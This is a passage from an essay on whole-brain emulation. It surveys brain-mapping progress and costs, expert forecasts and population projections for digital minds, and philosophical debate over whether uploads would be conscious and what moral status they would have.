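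The fruit fly brain is the largest in the table that has been completely mapped. Whole-brain models based on that map have correctly predicted how certain neurons respond and what certain circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. These predictions are better evidence than a fit to data the modelers already had, but they cover only a small part of what a fly can do.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. But the block is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Many of its connections lead to cells outside it. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

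The roundworm shows how much work remains after a nervous system has been mapped. Biologists published its first wiring map in 1986, but BAAIWorm, a detailed model from 2024, includes only 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons. Its builders checked their models of single cells against electrical recordings from five representative neurons. They then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from live worms. When they connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles, it produced one behaviour much like a real worm's, zigzagging towards a chemical source. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no worm simulation yet accounts for neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that affect how circuits work.

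Another group used recordings from 284 worms to train a model that could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate.

These results suggest that a claim to have emulated a fly or a mouse is more convincing if the model uses an accurate brain map, includes nearly all the neurons, and correctly predicts what happens when an experimenter silences a particular cell. A simulated fly that walks realistically is weak evidence, because a programmer can make a virtual insect walk without any brain data. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

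### What stands in the way

The main shortage is data from living brains. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its receptors or the chemicals it uses, which help determine how strongly it acts. Recordings of neural activity can supply some of the missing values and help test the model. Yet no experiment has captured every spike, or electrical pulse, from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a post announcing the report, sets the threshold at 95% of neurons and 95% of brain volume, and calls success plausible in the coming years for animals with under a million neurons.

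Physical limits make such recordings much harder in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose gathering maps, recordings and molecular data from the same small animals, using them to learn how structure determines function, and applying that knowledge to larger brains. A human upload would probably depend on inferring function from structure, which no one can yet do reliably.

Money is an easier problem to solve. In 2025 prices, mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows a trend towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost for a human brain to about $86 billion. But mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a zebrafish larva's, so mapping them may cost more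 than the trend suggests.

Most of the expense of mapping brains has been human labour. A 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, put the imaging for a mouse connectome at $200–300 million and the proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of neurons, at $7–21 billion. Newer software has since cut important tracing errors at least tenfold. Storage would also be a problem, because images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

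Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing speed, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain requires about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds.

Sceptics see little reason to expect a human upload when no one has yet built a convincing digital worm. They also point to the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and to the European Union's later Human Brain Project, which had a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected. An article on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website replies that no computer model of even a worm existed in 2005, while researchers now have complete maps of insect brains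 and much richer data.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that an emulation of a fly-sized brain could arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. It lists a mouse project at over $1 billion and a human one at over $10 billion. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades. Both forecasts call for caution because they come from people involved in the research, who hope to attract money and talent to it. Ralph Merkle also forecast in 1989 that the human brain would be completely mapped within a few decades, and it still hasn't been.

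A delay of a century or two would hardly affect the argument about the far future. Premise 1 would be harder to defend if the brain had no scale separation, or if scanning failed to preserve the necessary information. Even then, these problems would rule out only uploads, and the premise also allows for digital minds that engineers design from scratch.

### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly the capacity for welfare of a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one will be created was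 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, since they recruited partly through research groups and organisations that work on the subject. They point to a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which asked AI researchers and the American public when AI systems would have subjective experience. Both groups estimated a 50% chance by 2050, as the 67 experts did. This agreement is some reassurance about the dates, but it is not strong evidence because none of the respondents can yet test for consciousness.

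The 65% is not a forecast for uploads. Respondents thought that brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. The argument would depend more on premise 2 if the minds were designed, because the case for their consciousness could not rest on a detailed likeness to a human brain.

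Respondents also expected rapid growth. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. That capacity could be spread over many minds or concentrated in fewer, so the estimate is not a count of minds.

Shiller projects that there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, but he counts systems by their observable traits rather than by whether they have experiences. To count, a system needs several, but not all, of these traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. An unintelligent program with a coherent personality could qualify if it learned from its interactions with the world, while a highly intelligent question-answering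 program would barely qualify if it had no goals or personality.

In the median case, Shiller expects most digital minds to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer game characters. The less likely scenarios with the highest numbers include participants in simulations and replacements for office workers. Demand for workers, unlike demand for companions, does not have to depend on how many people there are. Whether digital minds ever approach the capacities in the last section may therefore depend on what their makers want them for.

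### Would anyone fill the capacity?

Populations do not always grow to the size their resources allow. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists overlook this when they multiply carrying capacity by time. For most of history, food and other resources limited how many children people could raise. People in industrial societies can support many more children, yet they have fewer. Worldwide, births per woman have fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3, and South Korea's figure in 2022 was 1.1.

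If the trend continues, the number of future people may be small even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites Geruso and Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. At 1.8 births, the total is still about 30 billion. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10¹⁴ future people for a biological humanity that stays on Earth, more than three thousand times as many.

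One reply is that groups with high birth rates will make up a growing share of humanity and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling rapidly in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Another reply is that technology will make parenthood easier, but Thorstad notes that washing machines, shorter working hours and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline so far.

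Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions, starting from a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity expands into space at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before its people move on to the next star, about five light-years away. This slows expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of the speed in Tarsney's model, so settlers reach only one eight-thousandth of the volume in the same time.

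Thorstad acknowledges that projecting birth rates over centuries is risky. Even a small chance of a much larger population raises the expected number considerably. Someone who is 99% confident in 30 billion future births, but gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴, should expect about 10¹² people, over thirty times the projection. Thorstad's objection is strongest against treating full capacity as the normal outcome.

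It is weaker when applied to digital minds. Thorstad leaves them out of his estimates, partly because their populations might grow in very different ways, and later grants that digital populations "programmed to value expansion" may be far more likely than humans to approach their maximum size. If he is right about both, digital minds matter even more to the comparison in this argument's conclusion. On Newberry's figures for the Earth, they would raise the number of future lives ten-thousandfold, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. If only 30 billion more humans will be born, the same 10¹⁸ digital lives would outnumber them by more than 30 million to one.

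### The economics of copying

Digital minds might multiply even if no one programmed them to value expansion. Hanson developed the economics of his 1994 essay at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Human parents need about two decades to raise a worker, and they rarely do it for profit. An employer could copy a trained upload almost at once. If markets are competitive, each additional copy pays for itself as long as its work earns more than the cost of the hardware and energy that run it. Employers therefore keep copying, and wages fall towards that cost. (Whether the copies would live well is a separate matter.)

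In such an economy, the upload population grows about as fast as people can build computers and power plants, as human populations once grew with the food supply. If a thousand uploads doubled in number every year, they would reach 10¹⁴, Newberry's estimate of the Earth's capacity, in about 37 years.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that high-fertility groups will take over also doesn't apply to uploads. Children may not share their parents' wish for a large family, but a new copy of an upload who is happy to be copied starts with the same attitude. If only a few uploads agreed to be copied, they and their copies would soon make up nearly the whole population.

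All of this assumes that employers want uploads in particular. A program with no experiences might do the same work with less computing power, and competition would then lead employers to run such programs on the available hardware instead of uploads. If humans remained the only customers, demand for workers might also run out before the sunlight to power them did. Uploads who owned property would be customers too, and demand could then grow with their numbers.

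Whoever controls the copying of an upload might have reasons to restrict it. A company that held the rights to an exceptional engineer's upload could, like other monopolists, earn more by renting out a few copies at a high price than many at a low one. An upload who controlled her own copying might refuse to be copied because every copy would compete with her for work. Either might also worry about theft, since anyone who stole one copy could make more.

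Governments could also limit the number of uploads. A country that gave uploads full citizenship would have a strong reason to do so, because if every copy had a vote, a candidate could win an election by copying herself. Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would allow time to prepare. Opponents feared that it would delay safety measures, or delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

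Competition could erode such limits. If one country or company allowed copying while its rivals did not, its workforce and output could soon outgrow theirs, putting pressure on them to allow it too. A single government with authority everywhere would not face that pressure and could keep the population small indefinitely. A limit would also have to be strict to keep digital minds rare. Even a limit of 1% of the capacity Newberry estimates for the Earth would allow 10¹² digital lives per century, a hundred times the number of biological lives.

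### The Doomsday Argument

Some philosophers doubt huge future populations on grounds of probability alone. Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument starts from a line of everyone who will ever live, in order of birth. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if 10³⁰ people will ever live, we are among the first 10⁻¹⁹ of them. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, which seems to make a much smaller total more likely. Newberry gives three replies. First, the argument is highly contested, and a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, cancels it exactly. On that principle, we should reason as though drawn at random from all possible observers, which makes our existence evidence for larger populations. Second, he points out that the argument leads to a Pareto distribution for the total number of people, in which very large totals are improbable but the average is infinite.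 That average matters to anyone who goes by expected value, but a modest total is still far more probable than a vast one. Third, he treats the argument as at most a starting point, which evidence about the lifespans of species, the energy of stars and the feasibility of space travel can revise. But much of that evidence concerns how many people could live rather than how many will, so it may shift the odds less than he suggests.

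## Would an upload be conscious?

Premise 2 implies that the emulated violinist would have experiences while she talked about her teachers and complained about her old bow. If she had none, she would not count as an upload. (Whether a mind without experiences could still matter morally is a separate question.)

Philosophers who expect the emulation to be conscious mostly rely on functionalism. In their best-known argument for it, a surgeon replaces a brain's neurons with silicon, one at a time. Opponents think a computer would lack something the brain has, such as the right physical structure or a living body.

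### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a mind is conscious because of how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states and the system's inputs determine its next states and outputs. A network of silicon chips could in principle follow the same rules as a network of neurons. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they are in corresponding states and share an organisation detailed enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. His principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences.

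He proposes this as a law of nature, not as a truth about what the word "conscious" means. We can imagine a functional isomorph with no inner life, just as we can imagine a universe in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false. The principle is therefore compatible with both physicalism and dualism, the view that experience is something over and above physical processes.

Two systems can behave identically without sharing an organisation. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) discuss their earlier definition, which treats two states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible series of later inputs. Under that definition, a giant table listing the right output for every history of inputs is equivalent to a brain. They now think a copy must also match the original's internal mechanisms. If suppressing a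 patch of the violinist's visual cortex would make her misread a score, suppressing the corresponding part of the emulation must have the same effect. The table fails this requirement because it has no corresponding part to suppress.

An emulation is a stronger candidate for consciousness than a designed program because it would copy these mechanisms. A designed program might discuss music by entirely different means, so a functionalist would need to know which kinds of organisation produce experience before deciding whether it had any. No theory of this is generally accepted, but the functionalist does not need one to judge an emulation. The violinist's brain was conscious, so a sufficiently detailed copy would share whatever organisation made the brain conscious. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, makes the converse point that if even duplicates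 of human brains would not be conscious, it is unclear why any artificial system would be.

Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description probably contains enough detail, with glial cells added if they turn out to matter. No emulation would be exact, so functionalists also need small errors to have little effect on experience. Kanai and Ma state this condition mathematically. If any difference in organisation produces a difference in experience at most L times as large, an emulation whose organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε has experiences that differ by less than L × ε. But nobody yet knows how to measure either kind of difference, and if L were enormous, a very good emulation could still have quite different experiences from the original, or none.

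### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers supports his principle by assuming that it is false and drawing out the consequences.

1. Assume that a robot with a conscious person's functional organisation, but with chips instead of neurons, has no experiences.
2. Imagine a series of systems that leads from the person to the robot. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would have, then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and continues until none are left. The organisation never changes, so every system in the series behaves as the original person would.
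3. The first system is conscious and the last is not. Somewhere in between, experience must either vanish abruptly or fade.
4. If it vanishes abruptly, swapping a single neuron for a chip can switch off a whole field of vivid experience. The basic laws of nature would then contain a sudden jump unlike any that physicists have found.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences. Chalmers calls this system Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe praises the players' bright red uniforms but experiences a tepid pink, and he complains about a roar that he hears as a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
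6. Both possibilities are implausible, so the assumption in step 1 is probably false.

At most, this shows that the robot would have experiences of some kind. A second argument, about "dancing" qualia (the felt qualities of experience), is meant to show that these experiences would be the same as the person's. If the robot would see blue where the person sees red, and the surgeon works in ten equal stages, at least one stage must change the colour experience noticeably. The surgeon could install the chips that make the difference at that stage in the person's head as a backup circuit, and add a switch between the two circuits. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience of the apple on the desk from red to blue or back again. But the two circuits do the same work, so the person would stare at the apple and notice no change.

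Chalmers originally found this even harder to accept than fading, but according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), he now regards the fading argument as the stronger of the two.

The switching argument also leaves open whether speed itself affects experience, which matters because many uploads might run much faster than a brain. A person couldn't be expected to carry on as before with a circuit in their brain that ran a thousand times too fast, so the surgeon would have to test a slowed-down version. Chalmers considers the idea that speed affects experience coherent but arbitrary.

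Both arguments assume that a chip could do everything a neuron does. If none could, silicon functional isomorphs would be impossible. His principle might still be true, but we could conclude nothing about computers from it.

### Could Joe be wrong about his own experience?

In Anton syndrome, people who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients have impaired reasoning, while Joe's reasoning works as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks Joe is impaired too, because his introspective processes are misfiring completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he is functionally identical to a healthy person, but the two sides disagree about whether functional identity guarantees a healthy connection between experience and judgement.

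Block's objection is fair, and Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis here, though he expects someone may find one. It is still odd to suppose Joe could be wrong about how bright, loud and painful everything is when nothing in his thinking has changed.

John Searle suggested instead that the patient would realise he was going blind and try to cry out, but hear his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could constitute the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly attribute it to the chips.

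Other critics defend the abrupt disappearance of experience. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience stays well above zero until the number of active neurons falls below a threshold, then collapses. He points out that they give no positive reason to think experience obeys such an equation. Even in their model, vividness falls through every intermediate value, so it doesn't make the jump that Chalmers ruled out.

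Mogensen himself suggests that consciousness could become indeterminate rather than fade or abruptly disappear. Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the bronze with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze statue, though it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else. Consciousness could work the same way if it is a pattern of brain activity, because as chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience of the game, and he has no other experience, not even a faint one, so no one who is definitely conscious is badly wrong about anything.

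Mogensen's reply requires a second assumption, that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of a single pattern that spans the brain. Without it, if the surgeon started by replacing all the neurons that handle vision, we might expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing, and to be unaware of the loss. That would revive Chalmers's argument. With the assumption, if it is indeterminate whether the larger pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

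Many philosophers reject one or both assumptions, but Chalmers cannot easily reject the second, since he accepts a similar view of the unity of consciousness, with some caveats. Other functionalists could deny the second assumption by citing evidence that visual experience arises from local activity at the back of the brain. But that evidence suggests that people can have experiences that never become available for report, which casts doubt on step 5 instead.

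Mogensen shows that someone can consistently deny that the robot is conscious, but he gives no evidence that it isn't. The replacement argument still makes this denial harder to defend, because anyone who makes it must accept extensive errors about experience, an abrupt disappearance of consciousness, or Mogensen's combination of vagueness and unity.

### From a silicon brain to an ordinary computer

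The last system in Chalmers's series has a separate chip for each neuron. An ordinary computer instead stores the state of each modelled neuron as numbers in memory, and a much smaller number of processors read and update these numbers.

Chalmers extends the series to cover such cases by imagining the neurons replaced with tiny people who pass signals to one another. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the components they are responsible for, until a single worker does everything by reading and rewriting notes. If the marks on paper keep the same causal organisation, Chalmers thinks the system still has experiences, though the worker does not share them.

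It is much more doubtful that the organisation survives in an upload than in a brain made of silicon chips. A reader could accept the whole argument about the silicon brain and still think that experience disappears when one processor takes over the work of a billion neurons. The objections below differ mainly in what their proponents think the computer would lack.

### Simulating and duplicating

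Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind, because a program only manipulates symbols according to formal rules. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers convince Chinese speakers, but the person writing them doesn't understand them. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their physical causal powers, and that a conscious machine would have to duplicate those powers, not just describe them. On his view, an emulation on ordinary hardware would represent the violinist's experiences without producing them, just as a simulated storm does not make the computer wet.

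Functionalists reply that the comparison holds only if consciousness is like the weather. A program that emulates a pocket calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If experience is more like addition than like rain, running the right process is enough to produce it. Kanai and Ma point out that "simulation" describes how an observer uses a machine. A computer that represents a brain to its users can also have the brain's organisation itself.

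They accept that many representations would fail this test. A film of a brain cannot respond differently to a different input, and a wiring map saved to a disk does nothing. They say the Chinese Room lacks understanding if it lacks the relevant organisation. If it had the same organisation as a Chinese speaker, Searle would need to explain what else was missing.

Kanai and Ma prove that a system with the same relevant organisation as a conscious brain would share its conscious properties. As they admit, the result follows almost immediately from their definitions, because they assume that consciousness depends only on organisation, which Searle denied. Their argument works against anyone who dismisses emulations just because they are simulations, but it leaves open whether brains have some further power that computers lack.

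### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers a precise account of what an ordinary computer would lack. The theory assigns a system a quantity called Φ (phi), which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes as a measure of how far the whole influences the parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. Under the theory, a system that is irreducible in this way is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious. Φ depends on the physical mechanism, so changing the software makes no difference to it.

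In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They suspect that the machine would consist of many tiny complexes with very low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. These complexes would exist on the timescale of the computer's clock, which is much shorter than that of human experience. If so, the emulated violinist would talk exactly as the original did, but would not be a single conscious subject.

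According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay and colleagues took the argument further in 2024 by claiming that a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory alongside its data, could match another system's functions perfectly without matching its experiences. The theory does not require living tissue, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) grants that a silicon brain could be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's.

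Kanai and Ma question two steps in the theory's treatment of computers. The first is taking transistors as the units of analysis, when combinations of many hardware elements might better reflect how the machine is organised. The second is the exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious only at the one scale where integrated information is highest. Without that postulate, an emulation could have experiences at the scale of its modelled neurons, whatever happens among the transistors. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted the postulate, and they acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the right scale.

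A version of Chalmers's argument also challenges the theory. Suppose engineers start with a conscious silicon brain and merge its chips, two at a time, until a single processor runs the whole system. The system keeps reporting the same vivid experiences. If Φ eventually collapses, then either the experiences vanish in a single merger or some system along the way is mistaken about them. The theory's defenders can accept this because they already hold that what a system does doesn't determine whether it is conscious, and they would say that Chalmers trusts introspection too much.

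### Living processes

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness may depend on being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he questions whether computation is enough and suggests that a conscious artefact may have to be more like a biological system than conventional digital computers are. He presents this as a reason for doubt, not as proof that conscious machines are impossible. The biological features that might matter include metabolism, cell membranes and the way an organism continually maintains itself. An emulation could calculate how a cell uses energy, but it would depend on external power and maintenance to keep running.

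Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, notes that people often treat whether consciousness is closely linked to biology as the deciding question. The kind of link matters a great deal. If consciousness requires a body that maintains itself, engineers might one day build one from other materials, but if it requires carbon-based cells, no chip could be conscious.

Kanai and Ma ask Seth's side to say what the living material contributes to consciousness. Metabolism might matter because it changes how neurons signal, in which case a detailed emulation could include those changes. Or it might contribute to experience without changing anything the brain does. Anyone who holds the second view must explain why replacing the living material would not change what a person believes and reports about her own experience.

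Every being that we know to be conscious is alive, which gives Seth's defenders some evidence for a biological requirement. The evidence is weak, because all the clear cases also have brains with a particular kind of organisation. We know of nothing that has this organisation but isn't alive, so we cannot tell from humans and other animals which of the two matters.

### Shared and shifting hardware

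Even a functionalist can doubt that an ordinary computer has the brain's organisation in the relevant sense. With enough freedom in labelling, someone could match a rock's states to a mind's and conclude that the rock thinks. Functionalists need conditions that rule this out, and Shiller suspects that plausible conditions would also rule out ordinary computers.

His argument starts from the way computers handle data. Neurons act on one another directly, and the same ones do a similar job for years. A number in a computer's memory does nothing until a processor reads it. The operating system may put the same data in different chips each time a program starts, and sometimes moves it while the program runs. Several processors may share a calculation, and whichever is free takes the next step. An investigator trying to find which physical parts of the machine amount to the violinist's auditory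 cortex would have to trace long chains of references through the software, and might get a different answer a moment later.

Shiller illustrates the worry with a "brain transducer", a machine that takes in a frozen brain and works out what state it would have entered next. The machine takes the brain apart, builds a new frozen brain in that next state from fresh atoms, and feeds the new brain back in. The series of brains goes through every state that a conscious person's brain would, but Shiller's intuition is that nobody is conscious. No brain in the series does anything, and no part lasts from one step to the next. An ordinary computer treats the states of an artificial neural network in a similar way.

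*Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024) turns these doubts into three conditions for having a functional organisation. Shiller later summarised them as concerning how long each part persists, how it relates to the underlying material, and what causal powers it has. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) introduces the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which a mind's main computational parts have their own dedicated hardware. Human brains, unlike minds on ordinary computers, are fairly enbrained, though not perfectly, since some regions take part in many different tasks.

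Dung and Kersten oppose extra conditions of this sort and defend the possibility of consciousness in conventional artificial systems. Shiller is ambivalent about how much most of the conditions matter, and he claims only that the transducer might lack consciousness even if functionalism is true. The machine in his case also freezes each brain, destroys it and does all the work from outside, so a reader who shares the intuition can't tell which of these oddities prompts it.

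Some of these problems have engineering solutions. A computer could reserve a fixed region of memory for each part of an emulation. A neuromorphic (brain-like) chip could go further, such as Shiller's example, Loihi, which stores the strength of each connection where it is used. The table compares what the main views imply for the two kinds of hardware, assuming a detailed and accurate emulation.

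| View | Ordinary computer | Brain-like chip |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism without hardware conditions | Conscious | Conscious |
| Functionalism with Shiller's conditions | Probably not conscious | Conscious if its parts are stable and act on one another directly |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious | Conscious if its physical causal structure is close enough to a brain's |
| Searle's view | Not conscious merely by running the program | Conscious only if it duplicates the brain's causal powers |
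| Seth's view | Doubtful | Doubtful unless it shares the relevant living processes |

A brain-like chip could therefore meet the objections of Shiller and the integrated information theorists, but Searle's objection about causal powers and Seth's about life would remain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) similarly identifies objections that, if correct, would refute the idea that computation is enough for consciousness but leave conscious digital systems possible. If such an objection is correct, an emulation on the right chip might be conscious because of its hardware as well as its program.

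A need for dedicated hardware would also complicate premise 4. The earlier estimates assume that any efficient hardware will do. If consciousness required each mind to have its own lasting physical parts, a civilisation could not run a thousand uploads by letting them take turns on one machine. The number it could run would depend on how many chips it had, as well as how much power.

### What evidence could settle the question

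The violinist's emulation would say that she was conscious and describe the sound of her violin, but this would not show that she had experiences. A faithful emulation copies the brain that produces such reports, so it would give them whether or not it was conscious.

Probability theory makes the point exact. Let C be the hypothesis that the emulation is conscious and R its report of experience. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a credence,

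P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C) ÷ P(R).

If the emulation is certain to make the report whether or not it is conscious, then P(R | C) and P(R) are both 1, and the credence does not change. Someone who gave the emulation a 40% chance of being conscious before the conversation should still give it 40% afterwards.

The same problem affects more elaborate tests. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an artificial system that hasn't been taught about consciousness starts to use ideas about it, for example by wondering about an afterlife. Shiller replies that any system with a human functional organisation would do so. In another of his examples, engineers encrypt only the numbers involved in pain, so that they no longer form an orderly physical pattern. If such order is necessary for experience, the emulation might feel no pain, but it would still complain about a headache.

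Testimony could still reveal a bad copy. If the emulated violinist says the world has gone dark, or no longer understands what people mean by "experience", the scan probably missed something. A normal report is therefore some evidence that the copy is accurate. It should raise a functionalist's confidence that the emulation is conscious, but should not persuade someone who thinks even a perfect copy would lack experience.

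Trying the replacement on oneself would not help much either. Chalmers imagines having the backup circuit installed and reporting a constant shade of red. He thinks this would be hard to dispute, though not proof. But he also says that we know the result in advance, and a result that both sides predict is not evidence for either.

Experiments on humans could weaken particular theories of consciousness. Researchers can compare brain activity when people notice an image and when they miss it, or disrupt a particular circuit and record what changes. Kanai and Ma propose using such interventions to find the internal organisation that accompanies consciousness. If integrated information theory made wrong predictions about human brains, there would be less reason to trust it about computers. But everyone in these studies has a living brain with persistent neurons, so the results cannot show whether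 life or persistence is required for consciousness. Shiller concludes that choosing between theories that agree about humans depends on simplicity and intuitions about strange cases, neither of which justifies much confidence.

### How opinion divides

Shiller describes functionalism as the most popular kind of physicalist theory of consciousness, but its critics include prominent philosophers and scientists. In his 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists Seth, Block, Searle and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. He cites them against the view that conscious AI is obviously imminent or already here. He also reports figures from a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers: 25% for AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. These forecasts were about AI in general, and someone could think an emulation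 would be conscious but doubt that anyone will build one by 2100.

Estimating a single probability for premise 2 requires combining credences in the rival theories with credences about hardware. Suppose someone gives functionalism 50%, integrated information theory 15%, and views that rule out any silicon mind the remaining 35%. Suppose she also thinks that, if functionalism is true, an ordinary computer has a 60% chance of meeting the theory's conditions for consciousness. Her credence that an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. For an emulation on a brain-like chip that met the conditions of both functionalism and integrated information theory, it would be 0.5 + 0.15, or 65%. By her estimate, the choice of hardware would more than double the chance that the emulated violinist has any experiences. But the builders could not learn from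 the violinist whether they had chosen well, and they might settle for ordinary chips if brain-like ones cost more.

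## How much would an upload's life count?

Suppose the emulated violinist has experiences and is therefore an upload. In the capacity figures, she counts as one life, on the assumption that her life matters about as much as a human's. Whether it does depends partly on her moral status (how much weight her interests deserve) and partly on her welfare (how well her life goes). If a drug helps one of a nurse's two patients far more than the other, the nurse should still give their interests equal weight, because the patients have the same moral status even though one gains more welfare.

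Uploads also raise measurement problems that rarely arise in biology. An upload could run a thousand times faster than a brain, and a million computers could run the same upload at once.

### Status without a living body

The usual case for equal status rests on two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence. If the upload thinks and feels as the violinist did, neither being made of silicon nor originating in a scanner lowers her status. Bostrom had already compared a preference for carbon over silicon to racism in *Ethical Principles in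 the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001).

Both principles apply only to minds that closely match a human mind. A designed mind may differ from any human mind in how it works and what it experiences, so its moral status needs a separate argument.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza start from the premise that if one being deserves more consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They argue that some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way and so would deserve the same consideration. They think that denying the first premise makes ethics arbitrary, and they expect critics to look for a relevant difference instead. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a being's architecture can matter only through its effects on these properties.

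A critic might object that the upload has no cells and no parents, so she is not a member of *Homo sapiens* in the biologist's sense. Philosophers often appeal to species membership to explain why a newborn, or an adult with a severe cognitive disability, has the same status as everyone else. But that explanation only requires membership to be sufficient for full status. Excluding the upload would require it to be necessary too, and then an intelligent alien pleading for her life would have a weaker claim than any human. The replacement argument also counts against this objection. If a surgeon swaps a patient's neurons for chips and she stays conscious throughout, it is hard to believe that she loses status while her character and experiences stay the same.

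A milder view grants the upload equal status but lets humans favour their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that states already spend more on their own citizens than on foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. They also urge caution, because people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Even where this favouritism is permissible, it doesn't change what anyone's life is worth. A father may rescue his daughter instead of two strangers, but that doesn't make their deaths a smaller loss than hers would have been.

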